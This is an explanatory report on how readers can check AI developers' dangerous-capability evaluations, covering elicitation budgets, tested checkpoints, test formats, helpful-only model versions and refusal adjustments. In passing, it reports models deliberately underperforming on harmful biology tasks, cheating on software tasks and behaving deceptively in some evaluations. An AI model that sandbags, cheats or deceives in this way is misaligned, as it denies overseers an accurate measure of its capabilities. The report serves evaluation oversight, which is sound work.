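The institute found nothing on elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. By the July 2026 edition of the index, Meta had disclosed more. Its report on Muse Spark described the harness for its cyber tests and said that staff ran some sensitive biology tests without external tools, so the scores were a lower bound. The same edition reported no information about dangerous capability evaluations in these areas from DeepSeek, Alibaba or the French developer Mistral.

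The comparison measures how much developers disclose, not how hard they tried to draw out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, for example, disclosed running cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.7 without extended thinking and at the default effort setting, though the model had a tool for reasoning between steps. Because Anthropic published this, readers can see the model might have scored higher with other settings. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

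### Comparing a budget curve with a danger threshold

A developer that tests its model at several budgets can plot the scores as a curve, which is much more informative than a single number. Suppose the developer in the invented example tests the model on a set of well-defended programs. It decides in advance that successful attacks on 20% of them would count as dangerous. Here are two results it might get:

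| Token limit per attempt | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million | 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 4% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Flat curve | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Every score is below 20%, and a developer that tested only at 5 million tokens would report 4% in both cases.

Because the score is still rising with the token budget, it gives only a lower bound on the model's capability. Each doubling of the budget adds three points, much like the roughly constant gain per doubling that AISI found in its cyber tests. If this continued, the model would reach 20% at about 200 million tokens. Judging by AISI's costs, an attempt of that length might cost $40 on average and perhaps $240 at most. The developer can truthfully say the model scored 13% with this harness and up to 40 million tokens, but it has no good grounds for saying the model is below the danger threshold.

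McFadyen and colleagues have a simple measure of whether a curve has levelled off. If $y(C)$ is the score in percent at the highest budget tested, $C$, then

$$g = \frac{y(C) - y(C/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

gives the current rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat a rate below 1 as weak remaining growth. The rising curve has a rate of $(13-10)/0.301 \approx 10$, and the flat curve has a rate of zero.

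The flat curve could support "below the threshold", but the reader first needs to know why it is flat. The model may have run out of ideas and kept returning to failed ones, or the harness may have stopped every attempt after 100 turns, so that hardly any used more than 10 million tokens and the higher limits made no difference. Both would produce the same scores. The developer can show which happened by publishing how the failed attempts ended, as McFadyen and colleagues did. They found that most unsolved attempts on FrontierMath ended because the model was repeating itself, while over a third on TerminalBench ran out of tokens.

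Even a curve that is flat for the right reason applies only to one set-up. Better prompts, a better harness or further training could raise the whole curve. A new harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, a much larger jump than the gap between 6% and 20%. The developer's case is much stronger if it tried several serious harnesses and the scores levelled off far below 20% with all of them.

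A curve that is still rising can occasionally support the claim too. Suppose the score is 3% at 40 million tokens and each doubling adds one point. Reaching 20% would take 17 more doublings, or over 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $1 million per attempt at AISI's average rate. A projection that far ahead is unreliable, but it suggests that a larger budget alone is unlikely to make this model dangerous soon; a better harness would be more of a concern.

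### How much effort is enough

Elicitation has no clear end point, so critics of a negative result can always ask for more, and a developer could reasonably object that no amount would satisfy them. If "you could have tried harder" counts against every negative result, reviewers can't use it to tell careful developers from careless ones.

The best standard for a developer's effort is what a credible attacker could do. AISI takes roughly this approach when it considers the skills, specialist knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker. OpenAI recommends testing safeguards against the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, and warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a danger. Under the European Union's code of practice, elicitation should likewise match the capabilities of potential misusers.

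This gives developers a sensible place to stop and makes their claims more precise. A developer can test the claim that "a criminal group with two skilled programmers, public tools and $10,000 would probably not get a working attack", whereas it is nearly impossible to establish that "the model cannot write working attacks". An attacker with that budget could make a thousand attempts at $10 each, so the developer needs to consider the cost of a success as well as the success rate. At the rising curve's final rate of 13%, each success would cost about $77 on average, which is cheap if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

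The main weakness of this approach is that the developer chooses the attacker. A company that wants to release its model could imagine a fairly incompetent one, so it should describe the attacker before it sees the results and explain the choice. It also has to allow for attackers having more time than it does. The developer may have two weeks to test, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, helped by falling prices and improved harnesses that others publish. A test that matches today's attackers could be too weak within a year, unless the developer leaves a generous margin or repeats the test.

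Matching an attacker's resources also makes little sense when the danger comes from a model that the developer uses internally, which could speed up AI research or act against the developer's wishes. The relevant resources are then the developer's own. In one software test by the research group Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. If a developer lets its model work at this scale internally, the developer learns little about the risks from a test that stopped at 40 million tokens.

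## Establishing which checkpoint, prompts and test format were used

A developer can run a test well and still publish a score that belongs to a different model from the one it released. This can happen in three ways:

- Staff test a checkpoint, and the developer then trains the model further, perhaps to fix problems that the tests revealed.
- Staff test several checkpoints over some weeks, and the safety report combines results from different ones.
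- The developer changes the model after release but keeps the name, so the score no longer describes what customers use.

Developers sometimes change models after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares the new model with the latest versions of older models, and notes that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. Providers may also change a model without changing its version name, for example to block a newly discovered way around its safeguards. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), outsiders rarely monitor for such changes.

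A score from a different checkpoint isn't necessarily misleading. A few days of extra training on refusals may barely change a model's knowledge of virology, but another round of training on programming could make it noticeably better at hacking. Readers need enough detail to tell which kind of change took place.

### Four questions about the version

STREAM already asks developers to name the versions they tested, but a reader who wants to know whether a score applies to the released model should ask four things about each important test:

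- Which exact version did staff test? The answer should be an identifier that also appears in the developer's records, since several checkpoints could count as "near-final".
- When did they test it, and when did training of the released model end?
- What did the developer change in between, including any changes to safeguards?
- Did staff repeat the test on the released model, and what were both scores?

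The last question matters most, because repeating the test well makes the other three much less important. Repeating weeks of work by outside experts may be impractical, but an automated test is usually cheap to rerun, at least on a sample of its tasks.

If staff tested several checkpoints, the trend in scores is also useful. A score that stayed flat over the last three checkpoints probably didn't jump in the final week, but one that was rising quickly may have kept rising. Anthropic says it generally bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

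### Earlier checkpoints in published safety reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes test results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and dates each version of GPT-5 tested. The ordinary version dates from July 13 and the helpful-only version from July 26. Readers can therefore tell that the versions were 25 and 12 days old when OpenAI published the report on August 7, but not what changed in that time. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the ordinary version scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. Because the versions differed in both date and safeguards, readers can't tell from the scores alone what caused the gap.

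OpenAI gave less detail about the outside tests of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It reported that Irregular had tested a "near-final, representative checkpoint" and that Apollo Research had tested a "near-final, representative version", but it did not date either one or describe how they differed from the released model. The missing detail matters little for Irregular's hacking tests, since OpenAI was already treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. It matters more for Apollo Research's finding that the model behaved deceptively in only about 1% of cases when not prompted towards a goal, because that result is reassuring and late training can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI did state that it had evaluated final checkpoints for its own conclusion that GPT-5.4 fell below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

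xAI has moved towards testing the final version. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company stated that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint". In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it stated that results came from the final deployed checkpoint unless it said otherwise. But the outside evaluators who tested the model's refusals had only an early snapshot, which is another word for a checkpoint. Outsiders often have to start before training is finished, so the most independent evidence in a safety report may concern a model that nobody ever released.

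The most complicated of these cases is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. In its summary of the risk findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but later explains that it used several snapshots in the biological and chemical tests. It took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have lowered the results. These scores came from expert red teaming (attempts to misuse the model), trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests related to known biological weapons. Anthropic does not identify which automated scores came from which snapshot.

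Anthropic disclosed that it considered the earlier snapshot representative of the final model, but that it had seen the snapshot occasionally refuse or underperform and thought certain weaknesses in scientific reasoning might be more pronounced in it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, partly because of weaknesses like these. Some of the evidence for that conclusion therefore came from a version that may have been weaker than the released model. However, Anthropic saw some of the same weaknesses in the final model and ran its two automated tests related to novel weapons on that version.

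A small difference between checkpoints can also matter when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic reported a score of 0.81 on one virology task, where scores above 0.80 counted as notable. Another checkpoint could easily have scored 0.79. In this case the difference would have had no consequence, because Anthropic was already applying the safeguards for that level of capability.

### How prompts change what a test measures

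Even with the right checkpoint, two developers can run tests with the same name that measure different things. In OpenAI's cyber range tests of GPT-5, for example, staff ran each of five scenarios with two kinds of prompt. One gave the model a goal and a login key, and the other also gave it a rough plan for reaching the goal.

Given only the goal and the key, the main GPT-5 reasoning model solved none of the scenarios. With the plan as well, it occasionally solved two. The smaller GPT-5 thinking-mini solved one scenario without the plan and four with it. Both sets of results are informative, but about different attackers. Someone with no hacking experience would probably have to rely on the model for the plan, while a skilled attacker could supply one.

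Developers also change public tests in ways that affect the score. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 tasks that involve attacking flawed web applications. It ran only 34 of them because of technical problems, withheld the applications' source code, and gave the model a general description of the task without describing the flaw. Because OpenAI disclosed these details, readers know not to compare the result directly with one from an easier set-up. They couldn't know this if a developer reported only the name "CVE-Bench" and a percentage.

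So that others can check a prompt, the developer should publish its full text, including any system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), and black out only the dangerous parts.

### The virology test that hid an improvement

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, asks models to find what went wrong in laboratory experiments. In its report on o3 in April 2025, OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the results for o3 and an earlier model, o1:

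| Model | Pick one correct answer | Identify all correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

In the easier format, o3 seemed no better than its predecessor, but in the harder one it was nine points better. A reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that progress in this area had stalled.

One likely reason is that the easier format no longer distinguished these models well. In that format, a model can pick the one correct answer without understanding the other options. With five options, a random guess at a single correct answer succeeds 20% of the time. A random guess at the full set of correct answers succeeds only about 3% of the time, because there are 31 ways to select one or more of the five.

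The harder format also magnifies small differences in knowledge. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole question right with probability $p^5$. A model with $p = 0.81$ would score about 35%, and one with $p = 0.85$ would score about 44%, so a four-point improvement on single statements becomes a nine-point improvement on whole questions. These whole-question scores match those of o1 and o3, although the real test may not fit the assumptions used here.

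The format also affects comparisons with people, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The usual expert score, 22.1%, comes from the harder format. Comparing o3's 59% with that score makes the model look 37 points better than the experts, but the difference is about 22 points when both take the test in the same format.

OpenAI was open about which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. OpenAI switched to the harder format for GPT-5 that August and explained why. The format may not explain the whole drop from 59% to 44%, because the early version of the test had a slightly different set of questions. The comparison between o1 and o3 avoids this problem, since both models took the same version each time.

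Smaller changes can reverse a ranking too. In 2026, Anthropic updated its software for the virology test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 outscored Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 with the old software, but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 with the new software. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems reasonable for gaps this small. It published both sets of scores. Any developer that changes a test should publish old and new scores for at least one older model, so that readers can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

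### What an outsider can learn by running the test again

Anyone with access to the released model can run a public test on it and compare the score with the published one. A test with private questions, like the virology test, requires its owner's help. Testers should copy the developer's prompt, answer format and settings as closely as possible, and run the test soon after release, before the model changes. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post, proposes that a team of one to three people run a standard set of tests on every major model released without a substantive safety report.

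If the scores match, the published result probably describes the released model reasonably well, though the developer may still have tested an earlier checkpoint that performed about the same. If they differ, the developer may have tested another checkpoint, but there are several innocent explanations:

- The outsider may not have the same settings. OpenAI ran its dangerous capability evaluations of GPT-5 at a level of verbosity, or length of answer, above the highest one that customers could select.
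- The product may add its own instructions. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, so a test there can give a different result from one without them.
- Another model may have answered. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators had to search separate log entries to find out which model had responded. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal, and could count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.
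- Scores vary between runs. SecureBio's results for o3 on the virology test were 44% in one publication and 42% in another.
- The safety report may contain a mistake. Two days after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test.

Researchers have developed more direct ways to detect changes in a served model. Some programming interfaces return log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that requesting the log-probabilities for a single output token, after a one-token prompt, can reveal changes too small for other monitoring methods to detect. An outsider who starts recording these values on release day can tell whether a later mismatch might be due to an update. Evaluators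 with early access could use the same method to check whether the developer released the version they tested, if the developer gives them log-probabilities and serves both versions in the same way.

*API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the text a model returns. It measures how surprising each response would be if it came from the claimed model, and counts how many responses are too surprising. The scoring requires a copy of the claimed model, so the researchers tested the method on models with public weights, such as Qwen3.8-27B. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights could use this method. Ordinary differences in how companies serve a model can also cause false alarms.

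### Identifying a model by a fingerprint of its weights

A developer could identify the tested checkpoint much more precisely by publishing a cryptographic hash of its weights file. The SHA-256 hash function, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The string also reveals nothing useful about a large model's weights, so the developer can publish it safely.

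The developer would compute the fingerprint of the checkpoint when the test begins, store it with the results, and publish it in the safety report. At release, it would compute the fingerprint of the weights it serves to customers. If the two fingerprints match, the tested and released weights are the same, and readers no longer have to interpret "near-final". If the weights are public, anyone can download them and check the second fingerprint.

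A mismatch is less informative than a match, because another month of training and a change of file format both cause one. Companies often store weights with less numerical precision to make a model cheaper to run, which also changes the fingerprint. The developer can record fingerprints before and after the conversion, and keep the conversion software so that an auditor can repeat the step. A helpful-only model made by further training will never match the released one, so its fingerprint can't show how closely the two are related.

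A matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and would share a fingerprint, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. The developer can take separate fingerprints of the system prompt, harness and test questions, and should also record the settings.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever computed a closed model's fingerprint. A developer could test one checkpoint and publish the fingerprint of another, by mistake or on purpose, and outsiders without the weights could not tell. To avoid relying on the developer's word, either someone independent has to compute the fingerprint on the machine that runs the test, or that machine needs secure hardware that reports it.

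## Checking claims that models without safeguards were tested

Even when a developer names the exact checkpoint it tested, a low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model refused to try. Scoring software usually marks a refusal as a wrong answer. Developers therefore often say they tested a helpful-only model or switched the safeguards off, to show that a low score reflects what the model can do.

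One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted all refusals and cautious partial answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. The figures correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 mistakes.

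If $c$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly and $r$ is the share it refuses, then the score $a$ that the same model would get if it never refused should satisfy

$$c \le a \le c + r.$$

OpenAI's adjusted score is the upper end of this range. SecureBio leaves out the refused questions instead, which gives $c/(1-r)$, or 38 out of 44 (86%) here. This estimate is reasonable if the refused questions were about as hard as the others, but a model may well refuse the most technical ones.

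An adjustment like this can sometimes show that refusals don't explain a low score, without any special version of the model. On a test about errors in laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes, and both scores were below the warning level of 54%. But the method works badly on long tasks, where a model may help with nine steps and refuse the tenth, and it doesn't help experts who need to work with the model for several days. For these tests, developers need a version that doesn't refuse.

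### Four versions that developers may mean

Phrases such as "without safeguards" can refer to at least four different versions of a model, and each one answers a different question.

| Version | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Saved before refusal training | What could the model do before the developer taught it to refuse? |
| Retrained to stop refusing | What could people do with the model if they got past its refusals? |
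| Filters disabled | How does the model behave without the separate software that blocks requests and answers? |
| Trained further in a harmful domain | What could someone achieve with the model's weights, suitable data and computing power? |

A version of the model from before refusal training may not exist. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. Developers who do this have to make a helpful-only model specially for the tests.

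A model can still refuse requests after its filters are disabled, and safety reports don't always distinguish filters from refusals. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it sometimes tested Claude Mythos 5.1 because that configuration "has no safeguards", but elsewhere describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1. Despite the phrase "no safeguards", refusals still meant that Anthropic needed a helpful-only snapshot for some biology tests.

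Neither disabling filters nor removing refusals gives a model the extra practice that comes from training in a harmful domain.

Vague labels have been a problem for some time. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without stating how often they refused. Meta described some hacking tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. Developers who use such labels should also report how often the model refused.

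### What recent reports say about each test

A statement that a developer tested a helpful-only model seldom covers the whole safety report. The claims need checking test by test, as in this comparison of two reports from 2026:

| Model and tests | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5: expert attempts at misuse, trials of how much the model helps people, automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot |
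| Claude Mythos 5: automated tests related to novel biological weapons, planning exercise for teams of biologists | Final model |
| GPT-6 Astra: four biology tests for the "High" threshold | Ordinary model, with scores adjusted for refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra: six biology tests for the "Critical" threshold | Ordinary and helpful-only scores in the text for four, a single score for the other two |
| GPT-6 Astra: cybersecurity tests | No helpful-only version mentioned |

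Anthropic said it used the final Mythos 5 in tests where refusals were not a problem. This is sensible because it avoids doubt about whether a special version resembles the released one. But it relies on another process claim, that the model did not refuse or hold back in those tests. A count of refusals would let readers check that claim.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a test from the company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package genetic material. Anthropic ran it on the final Mythos 5.1. OpenAI says in introducing its tests for the Critical threshold that it reports results from a helpful-only version because the tests cover areas where it has trained its models to refuse. But in the text on the Dyno test, it gives one score, 0.528, and attributes it to Astra without specifying the version. To compare the two companies' results, readers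 would need to know which version produced that score.

The missing label matters much less for Astra's hacking tests, because refusals could only have weakened the evidence that the model had reached the Critical level.

Some claims about helpful-only models concern dangers other than weapons. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets. Refusals, at least, did not produce a falsely reassuring score.

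Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its danger thresholds as the capabilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". Testing a safeguarded model is a poor way to check whether it has reached such a threshold if the model refuses. But Bowen and colleagues reviewed Google's report on Gemini 1.5 and found dangerous capability evaluations only for the safeguarded model. Google wrote that the model refused more often than its predecessors but gave no refusal rates.

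The framework has since grown. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. A claim about which version of the model was tested in one area doesn't show which version was tested in the others. Refusals are likely to affect tests on weapons far more than tests on machine learning research, so the weapons tests are the ones to check first.

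### When the version without safeguards is weaker

Training a model to stop refusing may also make it worse at reasoning or at following long instructions. A developer may also put less work into a version that no customer will use, or make it from an earlier checkpoint. The test then measures a model that complies with requests but is less capable than the released one.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful-only may degrade its performance. They note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them in two chemical and biological tests. The same effect could explain the 11-point gap between the two versions of GPT-5 on SecureBio's pathogen test, though those versions also had different dates.

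For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave both scores for four biology tests:

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Choosing proteins that bind to a target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

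The helpful-only model did slightly better on two of the tests and slightly worse on one. None of the gaps is large compared with the distance to the warning level, and some may be chance. In the last row, both versions of Astra scored zero, which is odd because the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on that test. Refusals by the ordinary model are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the helpful-only model also scored zero. OpenAI is retiring the test after finding that some interim checkpoints could work out from a variable's name how many correct answers to expect.

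For the protein test, OpenAI states that its results table gives the higher of the two scores. Even the higher score can understate the model's full ability. Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the warning level is 50%. The released version refuses half of them at random and scores 30%. The helpful-only version never refuses but has lost a third of its ability, so it scores 40%. The developer can publish both scores and conclude that the model is below the warning level, although its full ability is above it.

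Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 has a related weakness. The company acknowledges in a footnote that it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be "broadly similar". That may be right, but a modest loss of ability in the tested version could have mattered, because Anthropic described its conclusion that Mythos 5 could not replace rare weapons experts as much less clear than for earlier models. According to Anthropic's account of its methods, the planning exercise that gave the strongest evidence that the model could replace such experts used the final version, which reduces the concern.

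The expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 are harder to interpret. Biology experts who had tried both models rated it the same as Mythos 5 or lower, and one of three chemistry experts gave it zero out of four for usefulness. Yet Mythos 5.1 scored highest on most of Anthropic's ordinary life-science benchmarks. A weakened helpful-only version could explain this pattern, although Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the final model. The pattern could also come from using a small panel whose members had different tasks and expectations.

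### Checks that reveal a weakened or unwilling version

Most of these problems would show up in figures on how often each version refuses the kind of request used in the dangerous test, and how well each does on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Readers can judge the results on harmless tasks by Bowen and colleagues' definition, under which the version without safeguards should be at least about as capable as the one with them in uncontroversial areas, where neither refuses.

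They also give an example of such a comparison. They made helpful-only versions of five of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. The table gives the results for each original model first, then for its helpful-only version.

| Model | Refused dangerous chemistry requests | Refused general harmful requests | Correct on multiple-choice chemistry | Correct on common-sense test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
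| Llama 3.2 1B | 74% → 8% | 98% → 1% | 22% → 23% | 60% → 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% → 3% | 99% → 2% | 28% → 29% | 73% → 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% → 8% | 99% → 0% | 54% → 52% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% → 8% | 85% → 6% | 64% → 64% | 86% → 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% → 21% | 69% → 5% | 66% → 66% | 86% → 86% |

On this evidence, retraining need not weaken a model much. But the last row shows why the refusal rate has to be measured in the same domain as the test. The helpful-only Llama 3.3 refused only 5% of general harmful requests but about a fifth of the dangerous chemistry requests. A developer that published only the 5% figure would give readers too much confidence in a chemistry result.

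Multiple-choice scores may also miss some damage. The two smallest models' chemistry scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little room to fall. When the researchers asked for written answers instead, the helpful-only versions of the three smallest models gave fewer correct answers than the originals, despite refusing far less. Bowen and colleagues did not trust this measure much, because their automated grader was inconsistent and the scores showed no clear trend. The result is still a reason to compare the versions on tasks as long and open-ended as the dangerous ones. Difficult but harmless debugging tasks would suit the developer in the invented example, whose model failed 200 times to attack a well-defended program.

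The range given earlier provides another check. If removing refusals doesn't reduce a model's ability, the helpful-only score should be no lower than the ordinary score, apart from chance and differences in set-up. A clearly lower score means something besides the refusals changed. The developer should then either repair the helpful-only version or stop using its score as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

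Refusal rates don't show whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only Mythos 5 sometimes considered underperforming on harmful biology tasks as well as refusing them. A deliberately vague or wrong answer gets the same score as an honest mistake, and software that searches for refusals will miss it. Anthropic judged that this affected only a small fraction of tasks and did not change its conclusions. To check that judgement, someone would have to read the model's answers and, where possible, its reasoning.

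### What outsiders can test and what evaluators have received

The public can't run these checks on a closed model, or repeat the test behind its helpful-only score, because developers don't release the version without safeguards.

Outsiders who can't access a model without safeguards have a partial substitute. Bowen and colleagues had no helpful-only versions of o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough that the models almost never refused. The scores give a lower bound on each model's knowledge, so they can contradict a developer's report that its model knows implausibly little. However, answering such questions correctly doesn't show that a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

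In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that independent testers mostly worked with safeguarded models through ordinary interfaces. A few outside evaluators have received more access. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. It also provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire.

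METR's account confirms that OpenAI had such a version and let an outsider use it, but it confirms little about OpenAI's own tests. METR does not define "railfree", state how often that version refused, or give separate results for it, so readers can't tell whether it was as capable as the final checkpoint or whether OpenAI used it for the scores in its safety report. METR tested software tasks, where refusals probably matter less than in biology, and considered its own time estimates unreliable because the model cheated so often. It still concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

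The terms of access also limit what readers can infer. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

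OpenAI gives somewhat more detail about the versions of GPT-6 Astra that SecureBio tested. It reports that they were an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a "bio-railfree (helpful-only)" checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. The label suggests that OpenAI removed refusals in biology and perhaps nowhere else. METR's "railfree" model was not necessarily the same kind of model.

OpenAI also says which version produced several of SecureBio's results. The virology scores came from the ordinary checkpoint, with refused questions left out. The helpful-only checkpoint was tested on reproducing biological AI models from published papers, and it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Having an independent tester's results on a version without refusals is much better than having only the developer's word. But OpenAI's report doesn't give the ordinary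 checkpoint's scores on the same tasks alongside them, so readers can't tell from these results whether the helpful-only version had lost any ability.

Anthropic states that its outside testers may receive models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no sign that a third party had independently assessed the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although Anthropic did disclose outside assessments for other risks. Outside experts took part in Anthropic's own exercises, but that is not the same as independently testing the model or checking the company's conclusion. The post agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace rare weapons experts. Its criticism matters because Anthropic relied on a helpful-only version more in biology than in any other area.

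An evaluator with access to both versions could establish much more in a day or two. It could publish each version's refusal rate in the relevant domain and its score on a harmless test, then repeat one of the developer's dangerous capability evaluations on both. If the helpful-only result matched the published one, the developer probably tested that version or a very similar one.

### The case for publishing both sets of results

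Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because each set changes what the other means:

| | Released model reliably refuses | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found without safeguards | Risk is probably low, even if the developer publishes the weights | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
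| Dangerous ability found without safeguards | Release through an interface may be safe if the safeguards hold and the weights are secure | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

In their chemistry tests, GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. If a score of 60% on the multiple-choice test counted as dangerous, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before release, whereas o1 might be safe behind an interface. This example shows how to read the two results together, but it doesn't establish how safe the models were, because the 60% threshold was only an illustration and o1's compliance rate amounts to only about four to six requests.

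One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't help with a weapon even when it doesn't refuse, the released version's refusal rate hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates are still useful for planning, since the next model may have the ability this one lacks.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities depends on the helpful-only version, which has no safeguards, being as capable as the released one. Readers can't judge that without results from both. In Bowen and colleagues' survey of six companies, only OpenAI had published detailed comparisons of the two versions, in its report on o1. McCaslin and colleagues noticed in the same report that the safeguarded model scored higher than the helpful-only one. The other companies' helpful-only models may have had the same flaw, but readers couldn't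 tell from their reports.

### Why developers restrict access

A capable model that never refuses is dangerous to keep. After testing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access, without safeguards, to its biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Every additional helpful-only copy is another target for theft, and a thief would not have to remove its refusals. Bowen and colleagues accept that making such versions outside a company's normal training process can add security risks, but argue that strict access controls can manage them.

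These are good reasons not to release a helpful-only model to the public and to choose carefully which evaluators may use one, but weaker reasons to refuse all outside access. OpenAI served the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol to METR through an interface, so METR could test it without holding the weights. Bowen and colleagues want developers to give government agencies access under security and confidentiality rules, and the European Union already has a similar duty to give evaluators access to some models.

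Security concerns hardly justify leaving out the comparison itself, because a refusal rate of 8% and a pair of scores on harmless debugging tasks would give little help to someone building a weapon. A developer that has made a helpful-only model and run dangerous capability evaluations on it could produce these figures in a few hours. If it can't supply them even privately, readers should treat its negative results as results for a model of unknown strength.

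## Working out what sample counts and unreported results could hide

A developer can test the right version of a model with serious effort and still publish numbers that support weaker conclusions than they seem to. Its staff may have made too few attempts to catch a rare success, or it may have published only some of its results. Readers can often use basic probability to work out how much these problems could matter.

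### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible by the usual statistical standard:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this value of $p$ a 95% upper bound, and the shortcut $3/n$ the rule of three. After 300 failures in a row the bound is 1%, and after the 200 failures in the invented example it is 1.5%. The chance that the true rate is below 1.5% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on other evidence, such as whether a similar model has already succeeded.

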